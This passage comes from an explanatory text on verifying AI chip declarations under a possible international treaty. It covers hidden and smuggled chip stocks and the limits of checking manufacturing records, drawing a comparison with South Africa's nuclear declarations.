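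However, most of the unregistered chips would keep working for several years. A million of them could do the same amount of computation whether they made up 5% of the world's stock or 1%. But if every new chip went to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began.

Owners of smuggled chips would have the most reason not to declare them. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips inside China does not break Chinese law. A treaty that included China might therefore persuade some owners to declare their chips if it protected them from American penalties.

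Inspectors would have the same difficulty with the opening declarations of chips as they had with South Africa's declaration of nuclear material, which they could judge only by reconstructing what its enrichment plant had produced. If owners declared 20 million chips, inspectors would need to compare that figure with the number made. This would be easier for chips in one respect, because the manufacturing records belong to several companies in different countries, and a false total would have to agree with all of them. But those records would show only how many chips should exist. If factories had made 21 million, the other million might be in a secret data centre, a warehouse or a scrapyard. Inspectors could require proof of destruction from the first day of a registry, but they could not get it for chips that owners had already thrown away.
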